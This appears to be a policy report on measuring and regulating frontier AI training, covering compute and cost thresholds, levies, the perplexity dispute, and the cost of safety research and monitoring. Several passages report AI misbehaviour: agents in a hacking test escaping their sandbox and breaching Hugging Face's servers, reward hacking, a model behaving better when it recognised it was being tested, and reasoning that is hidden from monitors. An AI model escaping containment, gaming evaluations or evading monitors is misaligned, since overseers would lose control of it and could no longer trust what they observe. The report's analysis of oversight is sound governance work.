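Legislators and researchers have used or proposed several other measures. The table compares what each one tracks and how it would behave if unit cost fell with scale.

| Metric | What it tracks | Effect of a discount for size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Operations in the run | None | Each FLOP achieves more as algorithms improve |
| Actual cost | Money spent on the run | Looser for the cheaper buyer | Developers keep prices secret |
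| Standard-price cost | Compute, expressed in dollars | None | Moves with the reference price |
| Compute adjusted for algorithmic progress | Capability, roughly | None | Developers' efficiency is hard to measure |
| A fraction of the largest run | Distance from the frontier | Threshold rises slightly if the largest run grows | Depends on one developer's run |
| Company-wide R&D spending | The developer's resources | Looser for the cheaper buyer | Weak guide to any single model |
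| A levy that rises with size | Compute bought | Cancels the discount if β is right | Nobody has measured β |

A raw compute threshold treats developers the same whatever they pay per FLOP, but it favors those with more efficient algorithms. Suppose developer C gets three times as much out of each FLOP as developer D. Just below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, C can train a model that would take D almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That gap is larger than any plausible bulk discount. A gap like this may exist in practice, since IT之家 reported that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't see their data.

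Adjusting for algorithmic progress means multiplying a run's FLOP by an estimate of how much more each FLOP achieves than in a base year. Epoch AI estimates that the improvement is about threefold a year. At that rate, a threshold equivalent to the 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's October 2023 order would have fallen to about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which would offset about two years of progress. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers and considers that reasonable. He said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had fallen outside the rules because they relied only on the 10^26 threshold.

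However, one multiplier for the whole industry would preserve C's advantage over D. A separate multiplier for each developer would remove it, but regulators would have to rely on each developer's own estimate of its multiplier, which is a valuable trade secret.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run needs no estimate of efficiency. If cheaper compute at scale made the largest run 17% bigger, the threshold would also rise by 17%, and a few developers would fall below it. A larger problem is that capable models fall below the threshold over time. Suppose training a model with a certain capability takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP this year, exactly at the threshold. If algorithms improve threefold and the largest run grows fivefold in a year, the same capability will then take 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, while the threshold will be 2.5 × 10^26, about 15 times as much.

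Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating companies instead of models, with yearly R&D spending as a possible trigger. Measured in actual dollars, yearly spending has the same flaw as a cost threshold for one run, but the flaw matters less because companies' spending differs so much. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while Z.ai and MiniMax each spent less than $220 million over a year. A threshold of $1 billion would separate them whether or not OpenAI had a 21% discount. Yearly R&D spending also covers experiments and unreleased models, which a threshold for released models misses.

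The main difficulty is deciding what counts as R&D. Anthropic doesn't explain in its stock market filing how it divides compute between R&D and serving customers, and companies such as Google also do research that has nothing to do with AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable. They would rather count too much than too little, because companies will relabel work to get it excluded. They ignore work that uses little compute. The simplest version of their definition would count everything an AI company does. They would exclude some work, partly so that companies can still use compute for safety, but would drop some of those exclusions if regulators found them too hard to judge. If regulators measured the total in FLOP, purchase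 prices wouldn't affect it.

### A levy that cancels the discount

The thresholds above determine who has duties. A levy could instead remove the price advantage of larger runs. With β at 0.9, a run ten times larger than a $10 million base run costs $79.4 million instead of $100 million, so the levy would have to be $20.6 million.

Per FLOP, the levy is:

levy = base unit price × (1 − s^(β − 1))

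Here s is the run's size as a multiple of the base run's. With s at 10 and β at 0.9, the bracket is 1 − 10^(−0.1), or 0.206, so the levy is about 21% of the base unit price, or 26% of what the larger developer pays per FLOP. The levy would be 7% of the base price for a run twice the base size and 37% for a run 100 times the base size.

The levy is very sensitive to β:

| Scale exponent β | Unit cost of a run ten times larger | Levy needed, as a share of base price |
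|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 79% of base | 21% |
| 0.94 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 2% |
| 1.00 | 100% | none |
| 1.04 | 110% | −10% |

In the bottom row, the regulator would have to subsidize the large run. If it mistakenly charged a 21% levy instead, the large run would cost 30% more per FLOP than the small one. The plausible range for β includes both 0.94 and 1.04, so the evidence doesn't show whether the levy should even be positive.

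Regulators would also have to decide what a levy should apply to. The discounts depend mostly on how much compute a company buys, so a levy on large runs would miss much of the advantage. A company paying $1.95 an hour for all its compute would owe the levy on a run of 100 million chip-hours but not on a hundred runs of 1 million. Within one company, the larger run may already cost more per FLOP because of lost time and extra networking, and the levy would raise its cost further.

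A levy on a company's total purchases would avoid this problem, but it requires price data. Anthropic's contracts show totals in the hundreds of billions of dollars without the number of chips, and Google doesn't buy its own TPUs from anyone. A seller could also disguise a discount as free networking, cloud credits, or an investment in the customer.

### Is the discount a hidden subsidy?

The best argument for a correction is that developers should choose between one giant run and several medium ones based on what each would achieve, without public rules influencing the choice. A cost threshold does influence it, and in effect subsidizes developers who already have cheap compute. In the example, A can train a model twice as large as B's without any duties. But legislators can fix this by using FLOP or a standard price, without knowing β or anyone's contract.

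The case for correcting is weaker with market discounts. If a large order costs the seller less to fill, the lower price reflects a real saving, and a levy that cancelled the discount would make compute more expensive without making any model safer. If large buyers use bargaining power to force suppliers' prices down, competition law addresses that more directly.

If giant training runs endanger other people, that is a better reason to tax them. But the tax should then depend on the danger, and if A's and B's models are identical, they are equally dangerous. A tax equal to the discount would charge A for negotiating well and charge B nothing.

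The gain in neutrality would also be small. Even with β at 0.9, cancelling the discount would offset only about five weeks of growth in training compute. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, a much larger increase than the levy would have caused.

### Falling costs and the head start of large developers

Economies of scale also matter less than the rate at which everyone's costs fall. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one chain:

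performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, such as a lower loss. Both improve over time. This has an "access effect", meaning that a given level of performance costs less each year, and a "performance effect", meaning that a given sum buys more performance.

The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues cite a fall in the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or almost fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of that.

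A bulk discount enters the chain through f_h, because a large investor gets more operations per dollar. With β at 0.9, ten times the money buys 12.9 times the compute. Epoch AI's current growth rates (threefold for algorithms and 1.49-fold for hardware) imply that a fixed budget buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year. A developer with a tenth of a competitor's budget would catch up with the competitor's present model in about 18 months without the discount and 20 months with it, so most of the lead comes from having more money.

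Leading developers have increased their budgets faster than others, which widens their lead, and they keep their best algorithms to themselves. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of large investors and reach smaller developers later. The lead would narrow if useful performance had a ceiling. For example, a leader can't improve much on a classifier that is already almost always right.

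This supports overseeing the largest developers, at least for a time. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the period before a capability spreads to get information from the leaders, require thorough evaluations and build defences. The leaders' own stronger models could help with defence, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before others do. Correcting for economies of scale does not help with this, because it doesn't identify the leaders any better or lengthen the period much.

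Falling compute requirements are a worse problem for any rule that covers only large training runs or large clusters. In December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, backslashN worried about a proposal called Plan A. Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to use those advances. If the necessary clusters keep shrinking, some will eventually be too small to monitor.

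### Stopping just below a threshold

Any threshold gives a developer slightly above it a reason to move slightly below. For example, many duties in French labour law start at 50 employees, such as setting up a works council. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that between 1995 and 2007 the number of French companies dropped sharply at 50 employees, with a bulge just below. It estimated that the rules cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost the whole economy 3.4% of GDP on its main assumptions, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

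Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found that part of the French bulge came from companies reporting fewer employees than they had. AI developers could under-report compute in the same way, since they calculate their own totals and the European Commission accepts errors of up to 30%.

A small cut in training compute lowers a model's quality only slightly. Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game because using less of it gives a worse model, but this is right only for large cuts. If quality scales with compute to the power 0.15, a developer that shrinks a run from 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP to just under 10^26 loses about 4% of quality. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it would make up for the missing compute in about three months.

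Whether developers stop training just short of a threshold to avoid the duties above it depends on how burdensome those duties are. California's are light, mostly reports and a published framework, so developers have little reason to make a model worse to avoid them. Anthropic's disclosure is weak evidence against the practice. McCandlish said that many Claude models used much less than 10^26 FLOP, whereas a developer avoiding the threshold would stop just below it. The company also wants a lower threshold that would cover more of its models.

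A smooth levy avoids bunching because it doesn't jump at a particular size, and regulators can get some of the same benefit by adding duties in several steps. An actual-cost threshold would be worse than a compute threshold here because A and B would bunch at different sizes. Models just below 33 million chip-hours and models just below 67 million might then seem to come from two kinds of developer when the only difference was price.

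### Capability gained after training

Training compute thresholds also don't account for what a model gains from extra compute at inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every legal threshold. A model just under the American threshold would need only about ten times the usual inference compute to match one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Grok 4 was.

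At half of B's price, A can also use twice as much inference compute on each question for the same money. By Ord's rule, this is equivalent to about 1.6 times the training compute, and neither a compute threshold nor a standard-price threshold would reflect it.

The rule of thumb has limits. Extra inference helps most with long problems whose answers someone can check, such as mathematics and programming, and Ord notes that many techniques plateau however much compute they use. A hundredfold increase in inference also means that the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks, so fewer people could use the model at full strength at release. But someone could still concentrate on a few important tasks, using 100,000 times the normal amount of compute on each. One of Ord's scenarios, in which pre-training stays near GPT-4's scale, is out of date because OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen sharply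 in 2026, but his objection to thresholds doesn't depend on that scenario.

A training threshold identifies models that could be dangerous. If it also counted inference compute, the total would depend on how each customer used the model, and the developer couldn't know it at release. Ord suggests a compromise with two thresholds, one at 10^26 FLOP for all models and another at perhaps 10^24 for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this is more complicated and less clear-cut. By late 2026 reasoning models were common enough that the lower threshold would probably apply to most major releases, making the compromise close to a general threshold of 10^24.

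Heavy use of inference would also reduce the advantage of spreading one training cost over many users, because every user adds to the inference bill. Ord thinks this could leave more room for smaller companies. Developers would also have less need for one huge data centre, because they can run inference at many sites, and this would make it harder for governments to track frontier models by monitoring the largest data centres.

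### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a metric based on what compute achieves. He asked developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is the exponential of the loss, so GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1.

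A metric based on perplexity would not need a correction for economies of scale. A and B would get the same score for the same model, whatever they paid, and so would C and D, although C needed a third of the compute. thezvi quotes an employee of the evaluation organisation METR, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a much better metric than compute alone because efficiency gains drive so much of the recent acceleration.

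OpenAI gave two other reasons for choosing perplexity. The company has tracked it since its early models, whereas benchmarks soon become too easy. Perplexity also doesn't depend on whether people or AI did the research behind a model, which matters because Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. He expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. GPT-6.2 Astra was at 0.761, so one or two more improvements of 0.029 would reach that range.

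Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories test on different data, that perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, that it misses gains made after pre-training, and that nobody knows its floor. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed Reuters' observation that the proposal didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the conditions for passing the first limit focus on how well people can monitor the models.

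Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, sharing Anthropic's loss figures. He agreed that laboratories should pace themselves but argued against basing a limit on loss. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while barely changing its loss, so a limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". The relationship between loss and capability also isn't steady. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in its capability index.

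Kaplan's next objection is that a developer could game the metric by making its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or test on text in a slightly unfamiliar format. These changes need not hurt the finished product, and customers don't choose a model by its loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. Lowering a score on a capability index is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse model or lie about it, and an auditor is more likely to catch the lie.

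Even without cheating, losses are hard to compare between companies because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A limit of 0.70 would be meaningless for Anthropic, whose first Claude model already had a loss of 0.313. Anthropic's best internal model reached 0.225 in November, 28% below Claude 1. OpenAI's loss fell 26% from GPT-3.5 to its own best internal model. These similar drops don't necessarily represent equal progress, because the companies use different data and the lowest achievable loss on each dataset is unknown.

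Kaplan's most important objection is that a limit on pre-training would probably lead developers to train smaller base models and put much more compute into reinforcement learning. They might even slip ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. A badly designed reward can teach the model to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want, and more intense training makes this worse.

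As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the same round of later training:

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger the base model, the better it scored in Anthropic's automated audits. This is weak evidence for a claim about limits, because all four models come from one company and the best score is only 16% below the worst. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have made it behave better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also accepts that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it out, which is OpenAI's main worry, but he thinks the models used as monitors can improve at the same pace.

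OpenAI never proposed using perplexity alone, so the objection about reinforcement learning applies less to its plan than to a simple cap on loss. The objection about incentives is harder to answer. If a limit on pre-training is binding, adding other measures doesn't stop developers from moving compute into reinforcement learning, unless one of those measures also limits the gains from it. The industry has already made a similar shift quickly, since OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 once post-training gave better returns. A levy on large pre-training runs would encourage the same shift by raising their price.

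Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Developers might also wait a set number of days before using a new internal model for research, an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Loss and capability scores don't depend on the price of compute, but these measures together are much harder to administer than a count of FLOP, and each one gives companies more to dispute.

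Kaplan also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, and without limiting the speed of its research. A rule based on run size might then never apply to some of the most advanced developers, however carefully it adjusted for price. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. That favours counting a company's total compute rather than its largest run, and a total in FLOP would still treat A and B alike.

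## How does the cost of scale shape spending on safety research and oversight?

Some safety work gets more expensive as models grow, and some costs about the same at any size. Tools for examining a model's internals cost more to build for larger models, and monitoring costs rise with use. Experiments on small models stay cheap even as frontier models grow. Writing a risk framework takes about as much staff time for a $10 million run as for a $1 billion one, so large developers can afford far more oversight than small ones. How much they actually spend is mostly unknown.

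### Tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations, the numbers it produces internally as it processes text. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network. They record the activations at one point in the model, then train the autoencoder to rebuild them from a few active "features" out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a mention of a city.

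Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, its family of small open-weight models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that this took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, which comes to over 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Google DeepMind (2024) also put it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Although that is a large share of a training run, it would cost only about $45,000 at Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP.

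Storage may have cost more. The project saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations to disk, which would cost a cloud customer $450,000 a month at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, which would cost $2.2 million a month at the same price.

Training autoencoders to interpret a model takes longer as the model gets larger, partly because researchers have to run the model to collect its activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that training a set of 30 autoencoders on two GPUs took 17 hours for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 60 hours for one with 9 billion. Size isn't the only factor, since a set for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters took 37 hours.

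Ten times the training compute usually goes with about 3.2 times the parameters. If the cost of the autoencoders rises in proportion to the parameters and researchers use the same amount of text, covering a frontier model like Grok 4 as thoroughly as Gemma 2 9B would take roughly 0.4% of Grok 4's training compute, or $2 million. If larger models need many more features and much more text, the share could stay at 15%, or about $74 million. A company that can pay $490 million for the training run can probably afford either amount.

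Tools that follow a computation from layer to layer are harder to scale. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the simplest version connects every pair of layers, so its compute grows with the square of the number of layers. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and the smallest has 18, so depth alone would make the largest require about 12 times as much compute. By skipping calculations for inactive features, they got compute to grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but they built tools spanning every layer only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the three larger models, the multi-layer tools cover four layers.

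*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes autoencoders that OpenAI trained on a single layer near the end of GPT-4. The projects had different aims, but they fit a pattern in which researchers examine a smaller part of a model as models get bigger.

### Experiments on small models

Much safety research doesn't need a frontier model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training an autoencoder took about 24 hours on one A100 for a language model and about 30 minutes on one smaller graphics card for a toy model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a complete study that used 250 GPU-hours, or about $500 at $2 an hour. Almost all of that compute went to changing groups of features and observing how the model's output changed.

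The planning study was cheap partly because it used 26 ready-made autoencoders from Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind had already paid for them, and each new user adds almost nothing to the cost. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) tested released autoencoders for Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-2 models. It used at most 150,000 activations for each autoencoder, whereas Google DeepMind had trained each of its original autoencoders on at least 4 billion tokens.

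Safety research on small models would cost the same if frontier runs grew tenfold, but its findings may not carry over to large models. For example, of the Claude models that Kaplan compared, the one with the largest base model was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

### Testing and monitoring frontier models

Testing a frontier model's abilities requires running that model. The cost depends on the number of tokens it produces and the price per token, which is higher for larger models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote a 91-page report on the incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier told a panel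 that they worked unpaid, using $400,000 of API credits from OpenAI. That figure covers access to the models but not the researchers' time.

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the expanded system, in which classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. The investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.

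OpenAI estimates that safety monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. If it monitored all its inference, which cost about $8 billion in 2025, monitoring would cost around $1.6 billion a year. In August it required monitoring for a narrower set of work, mainly reinforcement learning and evaluations in which advanced models use tools, and all use of its Astra models with tools. The cost grows with use, so a bigger company can't lower its cost per customer by spreading it over more customers. OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

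Delay also gets more expensive with scale. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. In the hypothetical 90-day run on 10,000 chips, which uses up $40 million of hardware, two idle weeks would waste about $6 million, or about $62 million with 100,000 chips. A developer can reduce the loss by giving the chips other work, if that work isn't paused too.

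| Kind of work | How its cost grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools trained on a model's internals | With the size of the model | Gemma Scope: about 15% of one small model's training compute |
| Tests on the frontier model | With the price and number of tokens | $400,000 of API credits for one incident report |
| Monitoring | With use of the model | About 20% of the inference compute monitored |
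| Research on small models | Independent of frontier runs | 250 GPU-hours for a complete study |
| Frameworks, reports and audits | Mostly fixed staff time | No public figures |

### What developers disclose

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported the following May that the company had disbanded the team of about 25 without keeping the promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra GPUs. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

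The pledge was also hard to check. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The wording tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI grew. A fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the start of 2024 was about 1.2% of its capacity at the end of 2025.

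Giving a standing 20% of compute to safety would set a developer back less than it seems. If compute quadruples every year, the developer has as much left for everything else as it would otherwise have had about two months earlier. Two months can matter in a close race, which helps explain why companies want rivals to accept the same delay. thezvi, reading Anthropic's stock market filing, concluded that the company would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide agreement. He also thought Anthropic played down in the filing how much it was willing to pay for safety, though a company selling shares has reason to sound like a normal business.

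Anthropic's filing doesn't divide R&D compute by purpose, so outsiders can't work out how much goes to safety. Other developers disclose even less. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July assessment of nine companies, the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai's published answer included a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety.

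| Developer | What it has published about spending on safety |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The 2023 pledge and the 20% monitoring overhead, but no current share of compute |
| Anthropic | Total R&D compute, without a figure for safety |
| Google DeepMind | Compute for the first Gemma Scope, but no overall share |
| Meta | Names of its safety teams |
| Z.ai | "10+" technical staff |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No answers to the institute's survey |

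Outsiders have therefore tried counting people and papers. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* explained that this count was generous because it included temporary fellows and people with vague job titles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called it too low but wouldn't give their own figures. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff left out many people who reduce risks as part of other teams.

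At Cottier and colleagues' median of $330,000 a year, 373 people cost about $123 million, which is less than 1% of what OpenAI expected to spend on R&D compute in 2025 plus what Anthropic spent on research, training and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. Even if the true headcount were several times higher, the salaries would be small compared with compute budgets. Pay has probably risen since that median, but not enough to change this conclusion.

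Paper counts are a poor measure of the compute used for safety research. The Future of Life Institute lists 38 technical safety publications by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, and 20 in the first five months of 2026. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about a quarter higher, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending was growing three- or fourfold a year. The list leaves out unpublished work, and one paper can take a thousand times more compute than another.

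*How much of AI labs research is safety*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, used a language model to classify each company's research by title. According to the post, Google DeepMind's total is not comparable with the other two, because it comes from an index of papers and theirs come from posts on the company website. *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, a 2024 Semafor article, reported a Georgetown University finding that safety made up 2% of research across the whole AI field in earlier years. The Georgetown researchers used a broad definition of safety that included problems such as bias.

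### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers have much less compute and rarely get deep access to frontier models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic usually gives safety researchers $1,000 in API credits, and OpenAI gives up to $1,000. At Anthropic's 2024 prices, $1,000 buys 67 million output tokens from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 13 million from Claude 3 Opus. A standard grant therefore pays for roughly one serious benchmark run, such as the FrontierMath run in which o4-mini used 43 million tokens. METR and Redwood had 400 times as much for their report.

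More money wouldn't solve the whole problem, because interpretability research requires a model's parameters and activations, and API customers see only what the model writes. Companies select a few outside evaluators to test models before release. According to the survey, OpenAI and Meta had given evaluators "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and Google DeepMind had switched off its safety filters for them. None of the three reported giving an evaluator direct access to activations or parameters.

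OpenAI also gave only short access before release, with a longest continuous period of between two and three weeks, and capped the number of queries. Findings from that period are confidential unless OpenAI approves publication. METR and Redwood faced similar limits after the Hugging Face incident. Frazier said they hadn't seen all the relevant files, so they couldn't establish how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems.

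Open-weight models give outsiders much more to work with. DeepSeek has released versions of its models saved partway through training, which researchers can use to study how abilities develop. But DeepSeek and Mistral, which are among the most open companies, both got an F for safety from the institute's reviewers. Outsiders also need hardware to run these models, and small groups without a contract pay more for it, especially in a shortage.

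A few schemes give outsiders money or compute:

- In the US, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot aims to provide researchers with more computing power. Semafor judged in 2024 that federal measures like it didn't begin to keep up with the need.
- The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, to which OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026.
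- Google DeepMind's safety fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and recipients may get access to its models and research infrastructure.
- The OpenAI Foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year from March 2026. Its main areas include AI resilience, which covers independent testing, but it hasn't published how much of the money will go there.

These sums would pay for a great deal of work on small models, but they wouldn't let an outsider train a frontier model. They also come mostly from the companies that outsiders are supposed to check. OpenAI argues that API credits aren't a financial incentive, because evaluators use them for the evaluations. Still, an evaluator that depends on credits can't examine a model if its developer withholds them. Frazier called this a "tokenocracy", in which only people with tokens and GPUs can do the research that holds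 laboratories to account.

### Compliance as a fixed cost

Most legal duties on developers require staff work. Somebody has to write the risk framework, design the tests, keep records, report incidents and answer an auditor's questions. None of this takes ten times as long because the run used ten times as much compute. Suppose a programme of evaluation, audit and reporting costs $5 million, an invented figure, whatever the size of the run:

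| Cost of the run | Programme's cost relative to the run | If ten developers share the tests |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 14% |
| $100 million | 5% | 1.4% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.14% |

A fixed cost like this creates its own economy of scale. With the programme included, the $10 million run costs $15 million and the $100 million run costs $105 million, only seven times as much. β is therefore about 0.85, a stronger economy of scale than the evidence supports for compute itself. Between the $100 million and $1 billion runs, β is about 0.98.

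Exempting small developers removes most of this effect. The state laws apply their heavier duties only to companies that meet a $500 million revenue test, so a $5 million programme would cost such a company at most 1% of its revenue. The EU has no such test. A run at its threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $9 million at the March 2026 price of H100s, so the same programme would cost more than half as much as the run.

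The burden looks lighter relative to a company's total spending. Five million dollars is 2.3% of Z.ai's yearly spending on R&D compute, and 0.1% of OpenAI's in 2024. A second model also costs less to assess than the first, because the framework and most of the tests already exist.

Developers can share the cost of designing tests. The right-hand column of the table assumes that $4 million of the programme goes on designing tests and $1 million on applying them to a particular model. If one evaluator designed the tests for ten developers, each would pay $1.4 million. Sharing works best for dangers common to most models, such as help with making weapons, and less well for tests of one company's internal systems.

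Real figures for compliance costs are hard to find. The $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face report covered one investigation and excludes labour, and a yearly audit is a different task. There is no public estimate of what the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will cost. If ten auditors at $330,000 a year spent three months on an audit and used another $400,000 of model access, it would cost about $1.2 million. That is about 0.25% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

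Some developers already pay for outside review voluntarily. Anthropic's safety policy requires an external reviewer when a risk report covers highly capable models and its published version omits important information. An Illinois audit would therefore add less to Anthropic's costs than to those of a company with no outside review in place. Beyond the expense, detailed reports to regulators can expose sensitive information, as Casper and colleagues point out.

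Fixed costs also give large developers a commercial reason to support regulation. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute said that many of the large developers' safety concerns were sincere, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to cheaper competitors. A rule that cost every developer $5 million would hurt those competitors most. The revenue exemption protects small competitors, but not a large Chinese company with a cheap open-weight model.

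The largest developers could afford to spend much more on oversight than a fixed programme requires. A company making a $1 billion run could spend $50 million on oversight, or 5% of the run's cost, while a company spending $5 million on a $10 million run would be spending 50%. The extra money wouldn't necessarily improve oversight, because evaluators who have less than three weeks with a model can't make full use of ten times the budget. Large developers' resources would be better spent on longer access and more compute than on more paperwork.

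### Risks below the thresholds

The argument for exempting small developers is based on what they can afford, but a model that is cheap to train isn't necessarily safe. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a $5 million safety programme would halve that chance. The programme would prevent $5 million of expected damage and break even, whether the training run cost $10 million or $1 billion. If the initial chance were 1 in 100, the programme would prevent $50 million of expected damage, ten times its cost. A small developer might still abandon its model because it couldn't afford the programme, so the model's benefits also matter when deciding whether to grant an exemption.

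The largest developers can also cause harm that a rule based only on compute misses, as McCandlish said of the Hugging Face incident. A rule based on the company would cover this case, because OpenAI is far above any revenue threshold, but it would miss a small company that adapts someone else's open model. Tom's Hardware reported Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that is right, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could, within half a year, appear in a model that anyone can download.

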